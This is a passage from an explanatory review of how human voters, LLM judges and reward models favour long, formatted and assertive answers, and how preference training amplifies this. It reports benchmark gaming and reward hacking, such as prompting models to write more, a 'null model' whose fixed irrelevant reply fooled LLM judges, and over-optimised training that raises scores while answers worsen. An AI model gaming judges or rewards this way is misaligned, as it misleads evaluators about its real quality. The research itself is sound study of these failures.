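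An earlier part of the same study suggests how such misjudgements arise. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people an answer to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects their other judgements of it. If so, a neat layout could also make an answer seem more accurate, but the experiment did not test layout.

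*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on length. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and the rest with only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how confident the wording was. Different people saw the same question and answer with different kinds of explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more likely to be right.

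Short explanations made people more confident than no explanation, and long explanations made them more confident still. The data were more than 100 times more probable if short explanations raised confidence than if they made no difference, and 25 times more probable if long explanations raised it further than if the extra length made no difference. But longer explanations did not make people better at recognising correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time when both had long explanations and 57% of the time when neither had any. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% was small enough to be due to chance.

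This rules out one version of the defence, that people trust longer answers because the extra text helps them judge. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the multiple-choice answers, which came from subjects up to professional level, so the result may not hold for a programmer who can run the code. Steyvers and colleagues also showed people one answer at a time and never asked which they preferred. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, and asked which they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

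None of these experiments changed only the markdown. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which adding bold text or lists to the losing answer made it win, but the judge was GPT-4, and people may react differently.

### The case for counting style as quality

Defenders can accept all of these experiments and still argue that presentation is part of an answer's quality, because layout shows readers where to find what they need. *What Wins a Vote?* cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on signalling, which is the use of headings, emphasis and visual pointers to mark what matters in teaching materials. On average, people who had these cues remembered more, applied what they had learned better to new problems and reported less mental effort. Because these results measure learning, they are stronger evidence than a finding that readers liked the layout. However,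 the studies dealt with lessons, and a three-sentence answer has little structure for such cues to mark.

Rewording can also improve a text without changing its content much. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared human-written scientific texts with versions rephrased by a language model. They tended to find the rephrased versions clearer and more exciting, but a substantial number of the originals still won, and many pairs had no clear winner.

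People often don't know what to ask for, and a longer answer may include a warning or an alternative that they needed. Wu and Aji's experts, who were far better than the crowd at noticing errors, rated long correct answers 229 points above short correct ones for helpfulness, while the crowd's gap was only 62 points. The experts compared each version only a few dozen times, so their ratings are imprecise, but they don't suggest that only careless readers prefer longer answers. However, Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

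Defenders can also argue that a preference leaderboard ought to record preferences. Voters choose the answer they like better, and someone who likes bullet points has made no mistake. Anyone who adjusts the ranking has to decide which of the voters' reasons should count, and voters may have a better claim to decide that than a statistician does. Style control would also remove credit that a model earned by explaining things clearly.

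This argument works better for tastes than for mistaken beliefs. A voter who likes bullet points will still like them after someone has fact-checked both answers. A voter who chose the longer answer about stress because it seemed better informed would presumably change her mind on learning that drinking ten cups of coffee a day would harm her. She wanted an accurate answer, but her vote did not reflect that. The results on assertiveness and longer explanations are troubling because they also show people misjudging accuracy, which most of them presumably care about.

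Goedecke also argues that judging an answer differs from using it. A person who compares two replies out of curiosity can admire the longer one without having to use it. Someone debugging a program has to read the whole reply, perhaps dozens of times a day, and may come to prefer a more concise model. He offers no data for this, but if he is right, even honest, well-informed votes could be a poor guide to which model people would choose to work with.

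The evidence for bias is therefore stronger for length and tone than for markdown. Experiments show that longer explanations and assertive wording raise people's trust without good reason. Critics of headers, lists and bold text rely mainly on correlations in voting data, while defenders rely on learning experiments done in a different setting.

### An experiment that would decide

An arena could settle much of this by randomising how it displays answers. Two models would answer a visitor's prompt as usual, and the site would randomly show each answer either with its markdown or as plain paragraphs with the same words. It would have to leave tables and code alone, since they can become unreadable without their layout. Any difference in win rates between formatted and plain answers would then come from the formatting itself. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends a trial of this kind and predicts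 that, if layout works as a signal, adding or removing it will change votes more after one exchange than in longer conversations.

Votes alone would still not show whether formatting wins by helping readers or by impressing them. To test this, the site could ask some visitors a question that the chatbot's answer resolves, and record how quickly and how often they get it right. If formatting won votes and also improved understanding, defenders would be right to count it as quality. If it won votes without improving understanding, critics would be right to call the effect a bias, except for any part that reflects people's enjoyment of a tidy page. If formatting made no difference to votes, the coefficient for bold text on Compar:IA would have to come from the content that accompanies bold text.

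Length needs a different design, because lengthening an answer changes its words. Editors could prepare three versions of each answer: the original, one with padding that only restates it, and one with the same number of extra words that add new, accurate information. If the padded version beat the original, that would show a bias towards length. If only the informative version did, that would support the defenders' view that voters reward better content. Some voters could also vote again after seeing a fact-check, which would show how many of the first votes rested on mistaken beliefs.

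Such trials would need relatively few votes. If formatting raised an answer's win rate from 50% to 53%, a trial with about 2,200 decisive votes, less than 2% of the votes in the French study, would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The votes would be split between battles in which only one model's answer had formatting and battles in which only the other's did.

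## Do leaderboards judged by language models reward the same things?

Leaderboards judged by language models also reward length and formatting, but not in the same proportions as Chatbot Arena's voters do. In 2024 a developer could raise a model's score on these leaderboards just by instructing it to write more. Some newer judges pick a padded answer over a plain one with the same content, while others don't. Several newer judges also seem to favour markdown more than people do.

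### Replacing the voter

AlpacaEval tests a model on a fixed set of 805 instructions, which a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, also answers (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% by definition.

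Arena-Hard is closer to Chatbot Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 of the arena's prompts by topic and kept 500 demanding ones. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then rates on a five-step scale which of two models' answers is better and by how much. It rates each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the 1,000 ratings into a win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

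A run costs about $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on AlpacaEval. Chatbot Arena needs votes on more than 10,000 prompts per model, which can take weeks to collect. A developer comparing a dozen versions of a model can't wait that long for each, and researchers have the same problem. Singh and colleagues, for example, used Arena-Hard to measure what a model gained from training on arena data.

AlpacaEval's designers knew that the language model they used as a judge favoured long answers. They did not correct for this at first, because the human raters in their data had a similar bias and because they had built the test to develop their own model. The bias became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard and other developers had a reason to exploit it.

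### Telling a model to write more

Dubois and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain this way. They ran the same models three times: once with no special instruction, once asking them to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and once asking for as much detail as possible. The columns marked "corrected" adjust for length, as explained below.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
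|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

Changing a one-sentence instruction about how much detail to give moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers from 22.9% to 64.3%, a difference of 313 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level without such an instruction, but Claude had a clear lead when only Claude was told to write in detail. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, gained almost nothing, so length did not make up for poor answers.

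Some of the gain may be deserved, because a more detailed answer gives the reader more information. But a test that developers use to compare models shouldn't depend this much on a line in the prompt.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

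P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + φ·tanh(d) + i))

Here m is the difference in strength between the two models, and i adjusts for the instruction, since the baseline may be better at code than at poetry. In the middle term, which covers length, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length matters. The function tanh flattens out as d grows and never exceeds 1. It is 0 when d is 0, 0.76 when d is 1, and 0.96 when d is 2, so a second standard deviation of extra length counts for much less than the first.

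AlpacaEval estimates the length coefficient φ separately for each model, whereas style control on Chatbot Arena uses one length coefficient for all models. Adding a new model to AlpacaEval therefore leaves the other scores unchanged.

The second step sets d to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and averaging over the instructions gives

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of 1 / (1 + e^−(m + i))

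Suppose that m is −0.4, φ is 1 and i is 0, and that the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The exponent then contains −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives the model a 59% chance of winning. Removing the length term leaves −0.4 and lowers the chance to 40%, so the model was favoured only because its answer was longer.

This is a prediction, since nobody has given the judge answers of equal length to compare. If a model nearly always writes far more than the baseline, there are few pairs of similar length for fitting the regression. Like the coefficients in style control, φ also includes some of the effect of the content that extra words add.

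With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while Snorkel's preference-trained version of Mistral 7B, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight. In general, open models trained on preferences lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers. The same pattern would appear if preference training had lengthened the answers without anyone optimising for AlpacaEval.

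Correcting AlpacaEval for length brought its rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not yet have style control, so if AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had liked length exactly as much as Arena's voters did, correcting only the judge should have pushed the two rankings apart. Their moving closer suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers even more than the voters did.

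Developers can still game the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ brought this down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

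A model can score well on leaderboards judged by language models without answering the questions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard, level with the best genuine models. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 76.9% before the length correction, which raised it because the text was short. The result shows that an LLM judge can reward text that any human voter would reject at a glance, though it has little to do with a taste for style.

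### A judge that always picks the longer answer

Li and colleagues tested Arena-Hard for length bias by comparing its judge with a hypothetical judge that always picks the longer answer. The correlation between the models' scores under the two judges was 0.397, and it fell to 0.231 when they applied style control to the real judge's verdicts. The correlation between the models' ranks fell from 0.165 to 0.028. Even without style control, the Arena-Hard ranking was far from a ranking by length.

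Such a correlation doesn't show what one particular model would gain by changing how it writes. For that, Li and colleagues gave models different style instructions, much as Dubois and colleagues had done:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | With style control | Gemini 1.5 Flash | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
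| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for detail raised Llama's score by 9 points but Gemini's hardly at all. Asking for extra markdown gave neither model a meaningful gain, while banning markdown lowered their scores by 7 and 17 points. Both models seem to have already been using about as much formatting as the judge would reward.

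With style control, no instruction scored higher than the model's normal way of writing, and Li and colleagues conclude that models cannot game the adjusted score with length or markdown. That is true for these blunt instructions, but the adjustment may overcorrect. Llama's heavily formatted answers scored almost the same as its normal ones before style control and seven points lower after it. Either the instruction made the content worse, or style control penalised formatting that had not raised the score.

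Style also seems to explain some of the disagreement between this judge and human voters. The correlation between their rankings of 20 models was 0.949 when Li and colleagues adjusted only the human votes for style, and 0.986 when they adjusted the judge's verdicts as well.

### Style against correctness

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what Arena-Hard's verdicts depend on by having LLM judges compare answers on five criteria as well as overall. They then correlated the scores on each criterion with the overall score across models. Averaged over four judges, the correlations were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

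The high correlation for style is weaker evidence than it seems, because each judge gave all its ratings together. A favourable overall judgement could have raised the style rating, rather than the reverse. Human raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues made a similar mistake when they marked irrelevant answers as less factual. The correlation for correctness is also high, as one would expect if better models do better on everything.

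Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by changing one aspect at a time of the answers from a small model that did well on Arena-Hard. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again. The table shows how much of its score the model lost with each change.

| Change to the answers | Loss |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
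| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Shortening the answers lowered their scores nearly five times as much as making them wrong, even though the model that shortened them was told to keep every factual claim. Wu and Aji's crowd workers also penalised short answers more than answers with major errors. However, a judge can easily miss one false statement in a long answer, and an answer shortened as much as possible may lose explanations that a reader needs. The penalty for sarcasm is harder to defend, at least given how mild the penalty for being wrong was.

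Human votes may follow tested ability better than an LLM judge does. Feuer and colleagues compared eight models' scores on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena with their scores on two benchmarks that have known correct answers. Chatbot Arena scores had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with the two benchmarks, while Arena-Hard scores had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51. With only eight models, this difference is weak evidence, but a training experiment also supports it. A round of DPO raised one small model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8 while its accuracy on tests of knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. The model got better at following instructions and at safety, but by far less than its Arena-Hard gain would suggest.

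### Newer judges

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are now old models, and the latest measurements of their successors disagree about how much length affects a judge's choice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice, using 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a 2023 set of comparisons with expert verdicts. The correlation was practically zero, below 0.011 for every judge.

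Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs in which only the style was supposed to differ. In 50 of them, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. Other pairs set markdown against plain prose with the same content. An unbiased judge should call all of these ties. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one:

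| Judge | Markdown | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Three of the five judges favoured padding. Claude slightly preferred answers without it, though its score is based on only six pairs out of 50. When the extra length was useful, all five chose the complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time.

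Norman and colleagues tested the same five models and found no length bias in any of them, so differences between the tests must explain the conflicting results. In ordinary pairs like those from MT-Bench, the answers differ in quality as well as length, which may hide a judge's preference for padding. Even so, correlations this close to zero are puzzling. The judges matched the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs in which the experts had picked a winner, which suggests that length hardly mattered to the experts either, unlike most of the people in the studies described so far. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions. Their result is good evidence that current judges don't simply pick the longer answer, but it doesn't rule out a preference for padding when two answers are otherwise equal.

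Judges that read images as well as text are also swayed by wordiness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more than a change in the order of the answers.

The markdown scores are higher than the padding scores for every judge except Llama. Soumik could reduce some of the markdown scores but not eliminate them. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49.

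### People and judges on the same answers

Soumik also showed 30 of the markdown pairs to two people. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges. This is the most direct evidence that LLM judges favour formatting more than people do, but the study is small. With 30 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure could be as much as 18 points, so the gap is clear for the judge at 97% but doubtful for the one at 73%.

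*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found different human preferences. It used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists or flattery. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature and had to explain their choices. The study also tested reward models and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

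The reward models preferred answers with lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as the human judges did. This suggests a much stronger human preference than Soumik's 57%. His two annotators may have been unusual, or people may like turning a short answer into a list more than adding markdown to a whole page.

The LLM judges disagreed with people most often about length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so about half the time. The length result is harder to interpret because the rewriting sometimes added more than padding. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a longer, much clumsier one that also recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day, so a judge that picks it may be rewarding the advice.

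Adding markdown to every answer would therefore look like a large improvement to a developer who used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and like almost no improvement to one who used GPT-4o. Neither result would reliably predict how Chatbot Arena's voters would respond.

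## How can training turn a small preference for style into long, formatted answers?

Training can turn a slight preference for length into much longer answers, because a model can nearly always write more and keeps earning a higher score for doing so. In one experiment in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), people had preferred the longer of two answers only 55.7% of the time, but training a model on their choices lengthened its average answer from 100 tokens to 230.

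Training can amplify the preference at two points. First, a reward model may give length more weight than the people whose choices it learned from did. Second, the language model can then raise its score more easily by writing more than by becoming more accurate. Its answers keep getting longer until a penalty outweighs the reward for extra length. In most training, this is the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

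### A worked illustration

This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

The numbers that follow are invented to show how this works. Suppose that a reward model has learned the voters' tastes perfectly and scores each answer as

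score = q + b·l

where q is the answer's quality, l is its length and b is the weight that voters give to length. The scores work as in the Bradley–Terry model, so an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins 73% of the time. Suppose also that quality and length vary independently among the starting model's answers and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σq and σl.

Raising the average length by m adds b·m to the average score. The KL divergence of this shift is m²/(2σl²), so it costs β·m²/(2σl²). The cost grows with the square of the shift, which makes the first extra words cheap and later ones expensive. The gain exceeds the cost by the most when

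m = b·σl²/β

Quality has a weight of 1, so the same calculation gives a rise in quality of σq²/β. Both results are special cases of a general formula in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026).

Now let b = 0.25, σl = 1 and β = 0.25. (LMSYS's 2024 coefficient for length was also about 0.25, though it measured length differently.) The average length then rises by one standard deviation. If the starting model's answers to a question averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, they would now average 260. How much the answers improve depends on how much their quality varied to begin with:

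| σq | Score gained from quality | Score gained from length | Length's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 86% |

In the first row, some of the model's possible answers are much better than others, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the second row, they are all about equally good, so almost all the gain comes from length. The trained model's typical answer would beat the starting model's 78% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second. A developer might well be pleased with 57%, even though the answers would be longer and hardly any better.

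Style therefore matters more as answers get closer in quality, even if voters don't care about it any more than before. This could happen with everyday questions that a model already answers well.

The penalty β determines how far training goes, but not how the gain divides between quality and length. Length's share is

b²σl² / (b²σl² + σq²)

which does not contain β. A developer who doubles the penalty halves the growth in length, but also halves the improvement in quality. Doubling all the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different language models. A test that only counts how often a reward model picks the right answer would miss this difference.

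Even with b = 0, training will make answers longer if a model's better answers tend to be longer. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the illustration also applies to DPO.

### Why reward models overrate length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train versions of the small 2023 model Llama 7B on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions designed to make it worse.

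| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so they do not arise simply because some questions need longer answers. Of the three sources, WebGPT's annotators had the weakest preference for length, but the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length.

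To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of answers through the training of the reward models. For most pairs, the two scores stayed almost equal, which means the reward model never learned why one answer was better. The scores differed widely mainly in pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. When a reward model gave a much higher score to the answer people had rejected, that answer was usually the longer one.

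Length is easy for a reward model to learn because it can be measured the same way in every pair. Accuracy is harder because the model has to detect different kinds of error, such as a false claim about tax law in one pair and a faulty line of code in the next. The WebGPT reward model chose the same answer as the annotators in 61.5% of test pairs, only six percentage points more than a rule of always choosing the longer answer.

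### How much of the gain was length

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each range. Any gain that remained could not come from length. On WebGPT, it was 2% of the total gain in reward. Length's share was lowest on Stack, probably in part because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

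The 98% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before and after training were similar enough in length to compare. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as strong. WebGPT answers then averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but length still accounted for 85% of the gain, along with 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD. These shares are fairly close to the original ones, as we would expect from the illustration.

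Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. An answer earned the full reward at a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset, and less the further it was from that target. For comparison, they had the untrained starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared all of these with the starting model's ordinary answers. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

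| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained for length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training for length alone worked about as well as training on people's preferences. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from filling space with repetition, so it had to learn to be more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only models won just 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators doesn't explain the success of length-only training on either dataset, because the longest of eight answers were even longer but won only about half the time.

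This result gives some support to people who defend long answers, since a model trained only to write longer answers also wrote ones that the automated judges preferred. It is also evidence against the reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons but did no better than a token count. No people judged the final answers, so the experiment can't show whether readers would find them more useful.

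### Bold text, lists and emoji

Reward models can also learn to favour formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* tested six open models that score or compare answers, using 200 pairs of answers for each feature. The answers in each pair were identical except that one had its bold text, lists or emoji removed. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

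| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% |

Five of the six favoured bold text, but three clearly disfavoured emoji. Training with FsfairX would probably make a model use more bold text and fewer emoji, so the style a model learns depends on which reward model its developer uses.

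These percentages measure how consistent each preference is, not how strong it is. When two answers are identical except for bold text, even a tiny bonus for bolding means the bolded answer wins every comparison. The same bonus might be far too small to outweigh a factual error, or to change how a model writes when training includes a KL penalty.

The study then tested how much data it takes to create such a preference. The researchers started with comparisons scored by GPT-4 and removed every answer that contained the feature in question. They trained one reward model on the remaining data, and others on the same data plus a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won:

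| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% amounts to at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because the rest of the data contained no examples of the feature, which meant the reward model learned about it only from pairs in which the answer with the feature won. In real votes, heavily formatted answers often lose, so a few hundred one-sided pairs would probably have less effect. The experiment still shows that a developer can introduce a preference for formatting by accident, for example by adding a small set of well-formatted model answers as examples of good ones.

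Finally, the researchers used four of these reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. For each prompt the model wrote five answers, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and all four trained versions used more, including the one whose reward model had seen no examples of either.

Formatting increased even more when the model wrote new answers during training. In ordinary DPO, all the answers come from the starting model, so training can only choose among the styles that model already uses. In the repeated version, the model trains on 20,000 prompts, writes new answers in its changed style, and trains again on the best and worst of those. Each round therefore starts from more heavily formatted answers than the last. After one round, the model used about as much formatting as one trained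 with ordinary DPO on 60,000 prompts, and formatting increased further in later rounds. PPO, which also trains on newly written answers, had a similar effect.

*From Lists to Emojis* claims in its abstract that models can exploit such biases to rank higher on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The training experiments support part of this claim, because they show that models pick up the formatting a reward model favours. Any gain on Chatbot Arena would probably be small, because LMSYS found that voters give little weight to formatting.

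### When further training makes answers worse

In the illustration, weakening the penalty always improves quality, even if length also raises the score. Real training can reach a point where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell, following the curve

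true score = d·(A − B·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and A and B depend on the reward model. The curve has a single peak. A model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak loses everything it had gained and is back at its original true score. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, made the decline less severe. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, since the true score depended on how far the model had moved and not on how strong the penalty was.

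Gao and colleagues use length to explain why the true score falls. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the data that a reward model learns from. The reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, which may be correct for answers of 100 to 300 words. Training then leads the language model to write 1,000 words, a length that is rare in the reward model's data and at which longer answers are no longer always better. Under the assumptions of the illustration, independent random errors in the scores could not cause this fall. They would waste part of the training effort, in the same way that length accounts for 20% or 86% of the gain, but quality would still rise.

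This experiment used a reward model in place of people, so it covers only the errors that arise in copying a judge's preferences. If the judge also favours long answers more than it should, even a perfect copy will reproduce that bias. A developer who trains on human choices has to deal with both problems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models with a tighter limit on how far training could move them from their starting point. The second finding differs from the illustration, where the penalty doesn't affect length's share, possibly because length is among the first things a model learns and so makes up more of a small change than of a large one. Researchers still use the curve as a starting point, as *Revisiting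 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does.

### Newer reward models

Some recent reward models no longer favour length, and a few seem to penalise it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five recent models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct answer averaging 477. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank each correct version above the wrong answer equally often.

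The oldest of the five models, from 2023, had the familiar bias towards longer answers. It could not distinguish concise correct answers from wrong ones, but it often chose the correct answer once that answer was longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

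In a further test on general instructions, the average absolute correlation between length and reward was only 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The two studies used different prompts and answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real improvement. It may not apply everywhere, because the clearest evidence that newer models penalise wordiness comes from mathematics, where extra words can't make a result more correct, whereas in advice or explanation they sometimes add something useful.

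All five reward models still gave higher scores to confident wording. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and ranked the correct answer first less often when it was the hedged one. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in crowd workers, who noticed fewer errors in assertive answers. The reward models' scores also depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

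*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still treats the older biases as unsolved, and tries to correct reward models' preferences for length, extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. Removing one preference can also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in training, the model became overconfident and less accurate. Developers who use LLM judges to choose the preferred answers may bring the length bias back, since three of the five judges Soumik tested favoured padding.

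However, reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen answers by itself. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how accurately a second model can work out the original instruction from it. Extra text helps only if it is on topic, because irrelevant material suggests a different instruction. The paper reports that training with these scores improved results on every benchmark without making answers longer. All of the benchmarks had checkable answers, so it is less clear whether this would hold in open conversation. Still, the result suggests that answers grew longer in earlier experiments mainly because of what the reward models had learned to score highly.

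### Longer answers before Chatbot Arena

Researchers had noticed the growth in length before Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. Singhal and colleagues cite reports of it from 2020 and 2021, though other researchers had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that they had seen trained models at OpenAI give very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

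The later experiments did not involve a leaderboard either, so they show that preference training can lengthen answers, but not that Chatbot Arena made any company's models wordier. The preferences in *A Long Way to Go* came from human annotators, upvotes and a language model, while most of those in *From Lists to Emojis* came from GPT-4. The experiments also used small models and openly available reward models. Large developers keep their reward models private, so outsiders cannot check how strongly those models favour length or formatting.

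## Have developers tuned models for Chatbot Arena, and did the answers change?

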